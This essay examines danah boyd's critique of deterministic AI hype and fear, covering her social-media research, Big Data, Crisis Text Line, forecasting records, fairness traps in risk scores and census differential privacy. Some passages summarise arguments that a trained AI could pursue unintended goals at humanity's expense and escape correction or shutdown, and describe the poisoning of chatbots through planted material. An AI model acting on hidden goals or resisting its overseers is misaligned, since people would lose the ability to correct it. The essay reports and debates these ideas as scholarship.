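# danah boyd on AI hype, AI fear and the social life of technical systems

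## Who danah boyd is and where her critique comes from

danah boyd, who writes her name in lower case, is an American scholar of technology and society. She became known for her studies of how teenagers use social media, founded the research institute Data & Society in New York, and now holds a chair in communication at Cornell University. Much of her recent writing concerns artificial intelligence. She objects to people who promise that AI will bring abundance, and equally to people who predict that it will bring catastrophe. Both groups, in her view, treat the future as settled and stop looking at the employers, agencies and investors who are shaping it now.

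According to the biography in the Oxford Internet Institute's *OII 25th Anniversary Public Lecture. Dreaming of a Networked World* (2026), boyd took a bachelor's degree in computer science at Brown, a master's at the MIT Media Lab and a doctorate in information at Berkeley. She then spent roughly fifteen years at Microsoft Research, the company's in-house academic laboratory, and has been at Cornell since 2025. In her abstract for the lecture, she writes that she and her friends were hopeful about the internet but also naive, watching what young people, hobbyists and activists did with it and neglecting what the rich and powerful were doing. Over twenty years, she has shifted her attention from those users to the institutions around them.

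She relies throughout on the idea of a *sociotechnical system*, meaning a technology together with the people, rules and organisations that make it work, studied as one thing. A supermarket self-checkout, for example, includes a scanner and a scale, shoppers who do a cashier's work unpaid, one employee who watches eight machines and checks the age of anyone buying wine, a store policy on theft, and a head office that decided how many cashiers to keep. An engineer who tests only the scanner may find that it works, but whether the queue moves and whom the store accuses of stealing depend on the rest of the system.

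### What she learned from teenagers

boyd spent much of the 2000s interviewing American teenagers about MySpace and Facebook, and gathered the results in her book *It's Complicated* (2014). She described such sites as *networked publics*: spaces that networked technology creates, and at the same time the crowd that users imagine to be gathered there. Teenagers wanted from them roughly what she had wanted from the shopping mall, a place to be with friends.

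What a teenager said at the mall reached only the people nearby, whereas a post lasts, spreads and turns up in searches. Friends, parents and teachers, who would normally meet the teenager separately, all end up reading the same page, which boyd and others call *context collapse*. Her best-known example concerns an admissions officer at an elite university who had admired an essay by a young black man from South Central Los Angeles about leaving gang life behind. The officer then found the applicant's MySpace page full of gang imagery and asked boyd why the applicant would lie. boyd suspected that the officer had misread the page because the applicant had made it for people in his own neighbourhood, where the imagery helped to keep him safe.

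With the communication scholar Alice Marwick, boyd later described *networked privacy*, the ability to manage a social situation in which other people also hold and share information about you. Privacy settings do little for a teenager whose mother is on her friends list. One girl they interviewed was unhappy after a break-up and posted the lyrics of a cheerful song. Her mother took the post as good news, but her friends recognized the song from a film in which men sing it as they die, and they got in touch.

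boyd used the theory of *moral panic* to explain why adults who saw only the technology tended to see danger. In *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), the British sociologist Stanley Cohen studied the reaction to scuffles between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers, at English seaside towns in 1964. Newspapers exaggerated the minor damage and predicted worse, police and magistrates acted on the newspapers' version, and politicians and experts offered diagnoses and remedies. The two groups became what Cohen called folk devils, symbols of whatever troubled older people about the young. boyd recognised the same pattern in the alarm over MySpace in the mid-2000s, when American broadcasters and legislators focused on strangers who hunted for children online, although most sexual abuse of children is committed by people they already know.

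In a podcast interview, Reimagining the Internet's *danah boyd on freaks, geeks, queers, and lying to the US Census*, boyd compared social media to sewing machines and comic books, which adults also once expected to corrupt the young. She then applied the usual complaints about teenagers and social media (they believe false things, they can't concentrate, they are easily led into trouble) to people over 65 and television. The complaints fit, yet nobody proposes to stop older people from watching television. She added that bullying is worse at school than at home, but nobody proposes to ban school. In her view, the panic hides teenagers' loneliness. boyd (2024), in *Degradation, Legitimacy Threats, and Isolation*, wrote that her research had consistently found teenagers turning to technology because they felt isolated. If so, a ban would take away their refuge without addressing the isolation.

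The comparison with television exposes a double standard about age, but it does not show how much harm social media do to the old or the young. Cohen's theory describes a reaction and does not measure the danger, so anyone who calls a fear disproportionate first needs other evidence of how large the danger is. Some alarms about products harming children, such as cigarettes and leaded petrol, turned out to be correct. The same evidence is needed whenever boyd applies the pattern to subjects other than teenagers.

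### Big Data and its mythology

By 2012 companies and academics were collecting the traces that teenagers and everyone else left online, and boyd turned to what the collectors believed about this data. In *Critical Questions for Big Data*, boyd and Crawford (2012) defined Big Data as a phenomenon with three interacting elements. The first is technology, the computing power and algorithms that gather, link and compare large data sets. The second is analysis, the search for patterns on which people base economic, social, technical and legal claims. The third is mythology, the widespread belief that enough data gives access to a superior kind of knowledge that seems objective. Size hardly matters to this definition. They pointed out that a census can be larger than a collection of tweets, although only the tweets were called Big Data.

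boyd and Crawford's definition of Big Data was original in including mythology. An exaggerated belief still affects budgets and careers, so a critic who only corrects the technical claims will miss much of what is happening. boyd and Crawford also noticed that the belief had a hopeful and a fearful version. Some people expected Big Data to help with cancer, terrorism and climate change, while others saw it as Big Brother. They wrote that both the hope and the fear tend to obscure subtler changes, which is the outline of boyd's later complaint about AI.

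boyd drew the connection herself. In a 2017 interview for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, she said that "big data" had come to sound like surveillance and that many groups had replaced it with "artificial intelligence", often for the same techniques. That was a fair description of the bail and hiring scores she was discussing. It fits the generative systems that came later less well, and an argument that treats AI as Big Data under a new name inherits the weakness.

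The article poses six "provocations", and three of them return in her writing on AI. One concerns objectivity. People decide which variables to count and what to discard when cleaning the data, and a large enough collection will contain meaningless patterns. As an example, boyd and Crawford cite a demonstration that butter production in Bangladesh tracked the American stock market. Another concerns context. Phone records may show that a man spends more time with his colleagues than with his wife, but that doesn't mean he cares more about his colleagues. The admissions officer made the same kind of mistake with a single web page.

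The third is about access. Social media companies own the largest data sets and choose who may see them, so outsiders can neither repeat nor check what insiders publish. boyd and Crawford also warned that researchers who depend on a company's data will avoid questions that might annoy it. They argued this without measurements, and their own position was awkward, because both listed Microsoft Research as their address and Microsoft holds the copyright in the article.

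### Data & Society and who paid for it

The following year boyd started an institute, Data & Society, with Microsoft's money. Its *Statement on Organizational Independence and Gift Acceptance* (2023) acknowledges a founding gift from the company in 2013, and its *Funder List* shows no other donor for that year. The institute held its first event in March 2014, with guests from universities, civil society, government and industry.

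boyd had two purposes for it. She told the Carnegie Council that when a technology becomes a phenomenon people grow obsessed with the hype and terrified at the same time, and that she wanted a place to work out what anyone actually knew. She also wanted to support a kind of research that rarely happens outside universities, the slow qualitative kind in which a scholar spends months or years observing and interviewing. In boyd and Doyuran (2025), *A Sociology of Dragons*, an interview recorded in November 2024, she ranked the institute's gatherings and the networks that grew out of them above its publications.

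Other funders soon followed, and the 2014 list includes the Ford, MacArthur, Knight, Sloan and Gates foundations, the US National Science Foundation and an arm of Samsung. Inside Philanthropy's *A New Think Tank on Data and Society* put MacArthur's contribution at $1.2 million in two grants. Microsoft made its last grant in 2017. Since January 2020, the institute's written policy has been to refuse donors whose conduct clashes with its values or who might seem to influence its work. Most funders on the 2024 list are foundations, though it also includes a technology-ethics laboratory with IBM in its name. Some of the foundations, such as the Omidyar Network and Craig Newmark Philanthropies, spend fortunes their founders made on the internet.

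boyd regrets part of this change. She told Doyuran that the institute can no longer pay for research as deep as it did when corporate money was still "kosher", and that companies had been "so much more flexible" than traditional philanthropy about taking a chance on such work. The claim is plausible. An ethnographer can't promise in advance what two years of watching an office will turn up, and a company with money to spare may mind that less than a foundation that has to justify each grant. But boyd gave no comparison of projects under the two kinds of funding, and she was working for Microsoft when she said it.

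Critics of industry funding would reply that flexibility is part of the problem. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) compares large technology companies' funding of universities with tobacco companies' past funding, and describes how such money can shape the questions individual scientists ask and help a company find academics receptive to its views. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that half of the social media research in top journals has industry ties that should be disclosed (past funding, collaboration or employment), and that most of these ties are not disclosed. Research with industry ties also tends to focus less on the effects of platform-wide features, which is close to what boyd and Crawford predicted in 2012.

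The objection has some force when applied to boyd herself. She and her institute were open about their ties to Microsoft, unlike the researchers with undisclosed ties in the 2026 study, but disclosure can't show which projects nobody proposed. Her most direct attack on the companies and investors behind AI appeared in 2026, after she had moved to Cornell. That timing fits the objection, but the investment boom she attacks is also recent, which would explain the timing equally well. A correlation across a whole field can't show which explanation is right for one scholar.

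### A seat in the boardroom

Some of her views on institutions came from scandals close to her own work. The *Emotional Contagion* section of *Bit by Bit* describes how, for a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some emotional posts from the feeds of about 700,000 users, without their consent, to learn whether moods spread. In her essay *Untangling research and practice*, boyd argued that scholars who complained about missing consent procedures had overlooked what really upset people, and that the same ethics should cover research and ordinary business. In September 2019, days after the director of the MIT Media Lab resigned over his dealings with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, she gave an award speech at the digital-rights group EFF in which she called herself complicit in the systems that had shielded such men and demanded that ethics be part of boardroom decisions.

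boyd was a founding director of Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. In 2017 the charity's chief executive set up a for-profit company, Loris.ai, which from January 2018 held a licence to use the charity's conversations, with identifying details removed, to build customer-service software. Reierson (2024), a former volunteer, reported in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"* that the charity's website promised in 2016 never to allow commercial use, and that the promise was gone by July 2017. When Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, critics objected that a link to terms of service is not an acceptable way to get consent from someone who may be suicidal, and the charity ended the data sharing within days. Vice's *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of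 Everything* added that boyd had written to the federal communications regulator in 2020, praising the charity's data analytics and urging the government to rely on the charity instead of creating its own text line. The charity's later chief executive, Trujillo (2025), answered in *Response From Crisis Text Line* that Loris had taken no data after early 2020 and that the charity had gained nothing financially. boyd (2022) was more self-critical in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*. She wrote that she had voted to create Loris in the hope that wider training would reduce the need for a crisis line, while some fellow directors saw a way to lower the charity's financial risk. She also wrote that, as chair from June 2020, she had put staff grievances ahead of the Loris contract. She agreed that terms of service are not consent, admitted mistakes, and said that with hindsight she would have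 voted differently, though she still defended using texters' messages without explicit consent to train counsellors.

The episode weakens her authority as a judge of other people's data practices, because she understood the objections better than almost anyone and voted yes. It also supports what she says about institutions. The board approved the decision partly because the charity needed steady income, even though the board included a privacy expert and nobody disputes the charity's mission. She ends her account with questions for her critics, including whether a charity could ever properly pass what it has learned to a company that sells it, but she doesn't offer an answer.

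## Why boyd thinks AI hype and AI doom make the same mistake

boyd found a mythology in Big Data and later a similar one in AI. Elish and boyd (2018), in *Situating methods in the magic of Big Data and AI*, examined the myths behind the supposed "magic" of these systems. Their remedy came from anthropology, Madeleine Clare Elish's field. They wanted practitioners to think of machine learning as a computational kind of ethnography. Ethnographers routinely report how they got access to a place, whom they talked to and how their own position affected what they noticed. A machine-learning team with the same habits would explain where its data came from and what its categories leave out, and readers would be less likely to see magic in the results.

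Elish and boyd also hoped to free machine learning from "hype and fear cycles". The phrase doesn't explain what enthusiasts and alarmists have in common, but boyd offered an explanation in January 2024. She had just returned from a three-month, mostly offline sabbatical to find people announcing that AI would cure cancer and end drudgery, or that it would destroy journalism and democracy.

### If x, then y

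In her essay about that return, *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* (2024), boyd defines determinism as reasoning of the form "if x, then y", where doing x makes y inevitable, whether y is good or bad. To her, "social media will connect the world" and "social media will destroy democracy" are the same kind of claim, because both derive a social outcome from a technology and leave out the people who will buy, ban, misuse or ignore it. Social scientists call this technological determinism.

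boyd thinks people reason this way partly because it pays. Venture capitalists want to hear certainty in a sales pitch, and so, she says, does the National Science Foundation. Critics who predict disaster please their own funders and write better opinion pieces. Only the insults differ. Academics call inventors determinists who know no history, while technologists call the critics clueless and stop inviting them to the meetings where people design things. The optimists usually have more money and power, so the two sides don't argue on equal terms.

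She offers no evidence of how strongly funders reward certainty. Even if they reward it strongly, a motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false. A drug company profits from saying its vaccine works, and the vaccine may well work.

### What projectories are for

boyd is more patient with technologists' fantasies than many critics are. She takes the word *projectory* from Lisa Messeri and Janet Vertesi, who studied scientists and engineers at NASA. It means a projected future that a group uses to plan and hold together its present work. In *The Greatest Missions Never Flown* (2015), Messeri and Vertesi followed two large missions that planetary scientists had proposed again and again since the 1960s. Neither had flown, but both gave current research a direction because people treated them as the destination. boyd concludes that a measure of delusion helps big teams to cooperate and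 to get through years of uncertain funding.

At NASA, tight budgets and political pressure limit the delusion. boyd thinks AI companies face fewer such checks, and she uses this to explain the backlash against them. Outsiders can most easily check a company by damaging its reputation, so opponents produce dark projectories of their own. In her account, these predictions of doom partly substitute for institutions that nobody has built. She notes that many of the opponents are themselves AI researchers and developers, and that people deep inside the industry are asking for regulation, apparently sincerely.

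This is the most original step in the essay, and it helps explain why the warnings are so vivid. But it would explain them equally well if the warnings were correct, because people who saw a real danger and had no regulator to call would also try to frighten the public.

boyd doesn't conclude that anything can happen. She thinks that some futures are likelier than others, and that a new technology changes the odds by making some easier to reach and others harder. How much it changes them depends on the setting. A bridge that connects two big cities for the first time alters more lives than a bridge to nowhere, and chemotherapy helps some patients far more than others. In notation that boyd doesn't use, the determinist claims that P(y | x) = 1. boyd wants to know the difference

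P(y | x, c) − P(y | not x, c),

where c stands for the people and institutions already in place, and how that difference changes when c changes. A law can take the place of x as easily as a machine can.

She has since made forecasts of this kind herself. In June 2025, on the podcast AI for All Tomorrows, she said that AI's future is not inevitable but that present political and economic arrangements make a "really toxic" one far easier to reach than a joyful one. That claim is probabilistic, though vague. In the same conversation, she described people as either all in on AI or in favour of abolishing it, and said that reality would be "somewhere in between". This prediction is harder to reconcile with the 2024 essay, in which she accepted that both the best and the worst case could happen. It also needs as much evidence as a prediction of either extreme.

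### Bicycles and doctors

In a March 2025 talk, *We Need an Interventionist Mindset*, boyd used the history of the bicycle to explain how one possible future comes to look like the only one. The example comes from the social construction of technology, a school of research founded by Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker. In their account, athletic young Victorian men enjoyed the speed and danger of the high-wheeled bicycle, while many other people saw a machine that would throw them off. Inventors meanwhile tried out other shapes. The school calls such a period *interpretive flexibility*. It ends with *closure*, when one design becomes the standard and the others turn into curiosities. For bicycles, the standard became two wheels of equal size with a rider between them, facing forward. boyd stresses that rival groups fought over the standard and that no abstract idea of the best bicycle decided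 the matter.

boyd believes that AI is still in its flexible period and that companies and their investors want closure around their own products. Talk of inevitability helps them, because a business that believes a certain future is coming will sign up for it early. Critics who repeat the prediction in a gloomier tone help them too. boyd told Doyuran that many of her peers, "dear friends even", had adopted as much of the logic of inevitability as she had seen in the technology industry over decades. She asked scholars to stay critical without becoming determinists. But she named nobody and quoted nothing, so readers can't tell whether these colleagues call AI's effects inevitable or merely likely.

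The bicycle shows that people had choices, but they chose among machines whose behaviour they could see. On the podcast, boyd also cited VHS, which she said beat a better rival because rich and powerful companies backed it. She didn't mention that early VHS tapes recorded for longer than Betamax tapes, which mattered to anyone who wanted to record a whole film. Closure may therefore depend on what a product does as well as who sells it.

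For practical guidance, boyd turned to medicine. Technologists and lawmakers look for solutions, she said, whereas a good doctor makes an *intervention*. The doctor picks a treatment that will probably help the patient, watches for side effects, checks the result and revises the plan. With AI, somebody would have to collect evidence while a company or school system is adopting it, and have the authority to change course. Even a popular safeguard, such as putting a human in the loop, would need testing. She had already complained in her 2024 essay that pundits were predicting the disruption of whole industries while almost nobody was building ways to find out whether it was happening.

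Doctors learn from many patients, though, and can usually stop a drug that does harm. Someone who fears an irreversible AI catastrophe will answer that there may be nobody left to revise the plan. But medicine also has precautions against irreversible harm. Researchers give a new drug to a few volunteers in small doses before giving it to thousands of people, and doctors want stronger evidence before amputating a limb than before prescribing aspirin. boyd's model therefore has room for caution in advance, although she said little about it in the talk.

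### Is the fear of AI a moral panic?

On AI, boyd speaks of "hype and fear cycles" or a "frenzy" rather than a moral panic. She uses "moral panic" for children and technology, as in *Struggling with a Moral Panic Once Again* (2024), which discusses parents who hope to solve their children's problems by taking technology away. A moral panic consists only of alarm, whereas a cycle of hype and fear also includes investors' excitement.

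The theory would fit AI only in part. Journalists do exaggerate, and experts do compete to offer diagnoses. But Cohen's mods and rockers were young people with little power to answer back, whereas the companies that people now fear are among the richest in the world. Many of those raising the alarm also know the technology from the inside, while few of the magistrates and editors of 1964 could have claimed to know youth culture that way. Applying the theory always requires separate evidence of danger, which is hardest to find here because there are no past cases of human extinction to study.

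Some people dismiss the fear of AI by arguing that every new technology causes a panic that passes. Heisel (2026), in *Americans Didn't Panic About the Telephone. We Didn't Need To*, went through more than 40,000 articles from the telephone's first thirty years and found no evidence of panic. New technology evidently doesn't always cause alarm, so people who make this argument still have to explain why AI does and the telephone did not.

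The worried people also differ in age this time. In the panics boyd studied, adults feared something that teenagers enjoyed. Her lecture at Oxford in June 2026 included new data on what teenagers think of AI, from a team called Project Vibes led by Michele Ybarra. In a blog post, *New Paper Alert (plus a fun talk involving youth + AI)* (2026), boyd called the findings "a doozy". That October, in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026), a reply to accusations that Haidt's academic critics were working for the industry, she wrote that teenagers' hatred of technology companies was growing "exponentially" even as they used the companies' tools. She hinted that their feelings about AI companies were stronger still. Both remarks are previews, without a percentage, a sample size or the wording of a question, and it would take at least two comparable surveys to establish growth.

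Other surveys partly support her. CBS News reported on a 2026 poll by Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation of more than 1,500 members of Generation Z, a group that includes many adults. Anger about AI had risen nine points in a year to 31 percent, excitement had fallen fourteen points to 22 percent, and anxiety had stayed at 42 percent. Fortune (2026) cited a consumer survey in which 57 percent of Generation Z non-users said they were not open to adopting AI, compared with 32 percent of baby boomer non-users. That comparison exaggerates the gap between generations, because AI chatbots are so common among young people that those who don't use them have probably chosen not to, while an older non-user may just not have tried one.

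McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found milder views among teenagers in *How Teens Use and View AI*, a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in the autumn of 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the teenagers used chatbots, and 12 percent had turned to them for emotional support. More expected AI to affect them positively (36 percent) than negatively (15 percent). Pew conducted its survey before the Gallup poll and asked about expectations instead of feelings, so both results may be right. A student can expect to benefit from a chatbot and still be angry at the company that makes it, which is the combination boyd describes. It would be hard to call that anger a moral panic of the old kind, because the people who feel it know the product well.

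### Probabilities and precaution

boyd's description of doom as deterministic doesn't fit many of the researchers who worry about it. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Asked how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power, the median respondent answered 5 percent. People who give that answer think the catastrophe probably won't happen.

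Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can still favour strong precautions. Suppose that a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 units, and that a year of extra testing would mean a loss of 5 units but lower the risk from 5 percent to 4. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 without the testing and 0.04 × 1,000 + 5 = 45 with it, so the testing is worthwhile. If the testing lowered the risk only to 4.8 percent, the total would be 48 + 5 = 53, and the testing would not be worthwhile. The decision depends on how far a particular intervention shifts the odds, which is what boyd wants people to ask.

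She could reply that such figures are too unreliable to support this argument. Grace and colleagues also asked a narrower question, about extinction or disempowerment caused by a human failure to control AI, and the median answer rose to 10 percent. A narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the answers depended partly on the wording. The survey is also three years old. And if the imagined loss is large enough, almost any precaution will pass the test. boyd could add that a single figure for the risk from AI leaves out c, the setting, as if the risk were the same no matter who built the system or under what rules. This is a good objection to how people use such numbers, but it is no longer an objection to determinism.

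Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares come much closer to what she describes. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the form "if x, then y". They argue that engineers grow an AI through training, adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals themselves. The resulting goals may differ from the intended ones in ways that show only once the system is powerful. An AI far more capable than humanity would then pursue those goals at our expense, and we would get no second attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't predict when or how this would happen. They compare their forecast to knowing that an ice cube will melt in hot water without tracking its molecules.

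Yudkowsky and Soares think that building superintelligence would inevitably lead to human extinction, but they don't think building it is inevitable. They want an international agreement to ban it, and a successful ban would be a striking case of people refusing the future an industry had planned for them. boyd tends to conflate the claim that superintelligence is coming with the claim about what would follow if it were built. Her criticism of inevitability applies directly to a company that says "superintelligence is coming, so get on board," because the company treats its arrival as settled. To rebut Yudkowsky and Soares, she would have to show that extinction doesn't follow from building superintelligence, because some claims that one thing will lead to another are true.

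The disagreement is about whether the social setting would still matter much once a superintelligent machine existed. In boyd's examples it always matters, because people can redesign a bicycle or leave a social network. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a machine that people could not correct or switch off. boyd didn't address that possibility in the 2024 essay or the 2025 talk, so her general case against determinism doesn't refute their argument. But they need near-certainty at every step of a long argument about a kind of system that nobody has yet observed, and the ice cube is a poor comparison because people have seen ice melt many times.

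### Scoring the forecasts

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of AI predictions with what happened. Benjamin Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030. He found that superforecasters, the people with the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Todd had expected AI models to score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94 percent by September. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks they were only slightly so, but things they promised within six months tended to take six to eighteen months, up to three times as long.

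The best-known dark projectory of 2025 was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming and then advance to superintelligence within a single year. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, an estimate they raised to about 75 percent in July as more data came in. At the lower rate, the leap to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Todd, Lifland and Kokotajlo were all assessing their own work, and all of them expect AI to advance quickly. But other people can check their assessments because they had published figures and dates in advance.

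If hype means overestimating how fast AI will improve, most forecasters made the opposite mistake. boyd mainly objects to predicting a technology's effects on society from the technology alone, and an AI's score on a mathematics test doesn't show what will happen to mathematicians. Still, the forecasting results are a problem for anyone who takes "hype" to mean that the technology will disappoint. Commercial adoption also exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count it was $100 billion in July. Scholars who plan to study how offices adopt AI may ask the wrong questions if they assume it is a modest tool.

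The scoring also partly answers boyd's call for ways to check whether predicted futures are arriving. It worked because the forecasters gave numbers. Phrases like "somewhere in between" or "really toxic" can't be scored in the same way. Her own subject would allow firmer predictions. For example, she could predict that hospitals that buy a diagnostic system will hire fewer junior doctors within three years than similar hospitals that don't, which could be checked against payroll records.

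## How AI systems go wrong among people: missing context, contested data and lost skills

boyd's quarrel with determinism turns on the setting, because the same machine can do different things among different people. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, applied this to software that guides decisions. They were writing for computer scientists who wanted to build fair machine-learning systems. Programmers learn in their first course to treat a system as a black box with inputs and outputs, and to ignore whatever surrounds it. This habit, abstraction, makes code reusable. But fairness is a property of whole institutions such as courts and employers, so nobody can find it by looking only inside the box. Selbst and colleagues described five "abstraction traps", errors that designers make when they model a system without the social setting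 it will work in.

### One risk score, five traps

Many of their examples concern pretrial risk scores. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention until trial. A risk score uses past cases to estimate how likely the defendant is to miss a court date. A county might buy one because the vendor promises that it flags black and white defendants at equal rates.

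The county falls into the *framing trap* if it ignores how the judge uses the score. Suppose the score flags 200 of every 1,000 defendants in each group. The judge jails all the flagged black defendants but gives 60 of the flagged white defendants the benefit of the doubt and releases them. The county now jails 20 percent of black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. The vendor's promise still holds for the scores but not for who goes to jail.

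If the county next door buys the same software, it risks the *portability trap*. In a city with good buses, a missed court date might suggest that the defendant fled, while in a rural county it might suggest that their car broke down. Programmers can retrain a model on local data, but Selbst and colleagues thought this would capture too little of the difference between two courts. They compared such software to French generators that failed in West Africa because the engineers hadn't considered how villages would share electricity and pay for it.

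The *formalism trap* is the belief that a formula can settle what fairness means. In a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk score, journalists at ProPublica showed that its error rates differed by race, while its maker replied that its predictions were equally accurate for both groups. Both can be right. Say that 50 of 100 defendants in group A will miss court, and 30 of 100 in group B. The score catches 60 percent of them in each group, and 60 percent of its flags are correct in each group. It therefore flags 50 people in A, 20 of them wrongly, and 30 people in B, 12 of them wrongly. Among defendants who would have turned up, it wrongly flags 20 of 50 in A (40 percent) but only 12 of 70 in B (17 percent). The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova gave the general rule in 2017:

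false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR),

where p is the share of the group who will miss court, PPV the share of flags that are correct and FNR the share of absentees whom the score fails to flag. If p differs between groups, an imperfect score can't equalise the other three quantities. Somebody has to decide which error matters more, and mathematics can't make that choice. Selbst and colleagues added that the law often asks about reasons as well as results. An employer who fires a worker because of race breaks the law, while one who fires the same worker for another reason may not.

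Risk scores also change how courts behave, and designers who ignore this fall into the *ripple effect trap*. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resent a company's intrusion. Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in 2011. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges there changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits, and that pretrial release rose only slightly.

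Finally, a county that asks only which score to buy falls into the *solutionism trap*, because it never considers whether it needs one. In New York City, Alissa Fishbane, Aurélie Ouss and Anuj Shah (2020) found that redesigning the paper summons to make it easy to see when and where to appear reduced missed court dates by 13 percent.

The weakness of this framework is that it gives designers no clear point at which to stop adding context. Selbst and colleagues conceded that a model of everything would lose the benefits of abstraction, and they advised including at least one social element along with the technical ones. Refusing to build the tool leaves defendants to the unaided judgement of judges, which may be worse. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) estimated from New York data that an algorithm could cut pretrial jailing by up to 42 percent without more missed court dates. But that reduction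 depends on the algorithm's decisions taking effect, and what happened in Kentucky makes that doubtful.

People may also set out to deceive a system. In her 2017 talk *Your Data Is Being Manipulated*, boyd warned engineers that others would plant material for their models to learn from. With Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft's Bing, she later described *data voids*, search terms for which little reliable material exists. Few people had searched for Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town, before a gunman attacked its church in 2017. Agitators rushed to fill the results with false claims that he belonged to the far left. Language models are also vulnerable, though researchers disagree about how much. In March 2025, the rating company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated false stories from a pro-Russian network of websites 33 percent of the time. In *LLM Grooming or Data Voids?*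 (2025), Maxim Alyukov and colleagues found a rate of only 5 percent and attributed most of the failures to a shortage of reputable sources on obscure questions.

### Noise in the census

boyd's most detailed case is the 2020 US census, where the designers were careful public servants and the mathematics was sound. Federal law forbids the Census Bureau to publish figures that identify anyone. It also publishes billions of statistics, many of them for single blocks, which had 29 residents on average in 2010. In 2003 computer scientists proved that someone with enough statistics about a database can reconstruct the individual records. The bureau had been altering its data since 1990, mainly by swapping unusual households with others nearby, but it kept the details secret because the protection depended on secrecy. For 2020 it chose a method whose workings it could publish.

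That method relied on *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much published statistics can reveal about any one person. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one person's record, and any set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E].

The published figures would have been nearly as likely if your answers had been different. The parameter ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1 the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.11, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. A larger ε means less noise and weaker protection. Statisticians call the total ε a budget because each published table uses up part of it.

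The bureau used a related definition. The National Academies' *Assessing the 2020 Census* (2023) gives the condition as Dα(M(x) ‖ M(x′)) ≤ ρα for all α > 1, where Dα measures the distance between the two distributions of results. Statisticians can convert ρ into an ε if they also allow a tiny probability of a larger loss. The Census Bureau (2021) set ε at 19.61 for the redistricting data, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. Its early test data had used 4.0 for people, and a later version had used 10.3, according to the bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget* (2021).

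Under the simple inequality, an epsilon of 17.14 would allow a factor of about 28 million, which is a very weak guarantee. The demographer Steven Ruggles told reporters, in a story carried by News Center Maine, that the method's inventors regarded such a high epsilon as "pointless". The bureau divided the budget among many tables and levels of geography, so each figure received a small share and considerably more noise than the total suggests. But the total still limits what someone could learn by combining all the figures.

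Noise distorts counts most in small places. A simple method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution (a sharp peak at zero with a tail on each side) of scale 1/ε. If the count for a block with four residents gets ε = 0.5, the scale is 2. The count then moves by more than two people, half the block, in 37 percent of draws, and it falls below zero in about 7 percent. The same noise would be negligible in a city of 40,000.

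The bureau had decided in advance that its output must look like records of individual people, which ruled out negative residents. If a program simply replaced negative counts with zero, a block of empty houses would keep the upward errors and lose the downward ones, gaining one imaginary resident on average. Because the bureau published exact state totals, a program that added a thousand people across a thousand such blocks would have to remove a thousand from elsewhere. The bureau's real procedure was more sophisticated, but early versions also inflated the population counts of small places. In *Differential Perspectives*, an essay first published in 2022, boyd and Sarathy write that most of the complaints about quality concerned this later processing rather than the noise itself.

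### Why users stopped trusting it

The trouble began in July 2018, when the Census Bureau asked the public which census data they used. As the historian Dan Bouk and boyd recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Democracy's Data Infrastructure*, the notice didn't mention that the bureau was planning to give up some accuracy to protect confidentiality. Users replied that they needed all of the data and needed it to be accurate.

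boyd and Sarathy, who drew on four years of fieldwork and 47 interviews, explain why further communication made matters worse. The bureau published computer code, which most users didn't want, and then ran its old 2010 records through the new system so that people could see the effect. Users compared the results with the 2010 figures they had relied on for years, and were alarmed. Officials answered that those figures weren't the truth either, because the bureau had altered them too. To many users this felt like a bait-and-switch. They couldn't check for themselves, since the unaltered file is confidential. Experts in differential privacy might have defended the system, but the bureau didn't give them the noisy counts from before the later processing, so they declined to endorse it in full.

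boyd and Sarathy conclude that the bureau had broken a *statistical imaginary*, a shared belief in the census as a neutral, exact count, and had offered nothing to replace it. The episode shows two of the 2019 traps at work on privacy instead of fairness. A formal definition couldn't settle what users meant by good data, and the new method changed how they saw the old figures.

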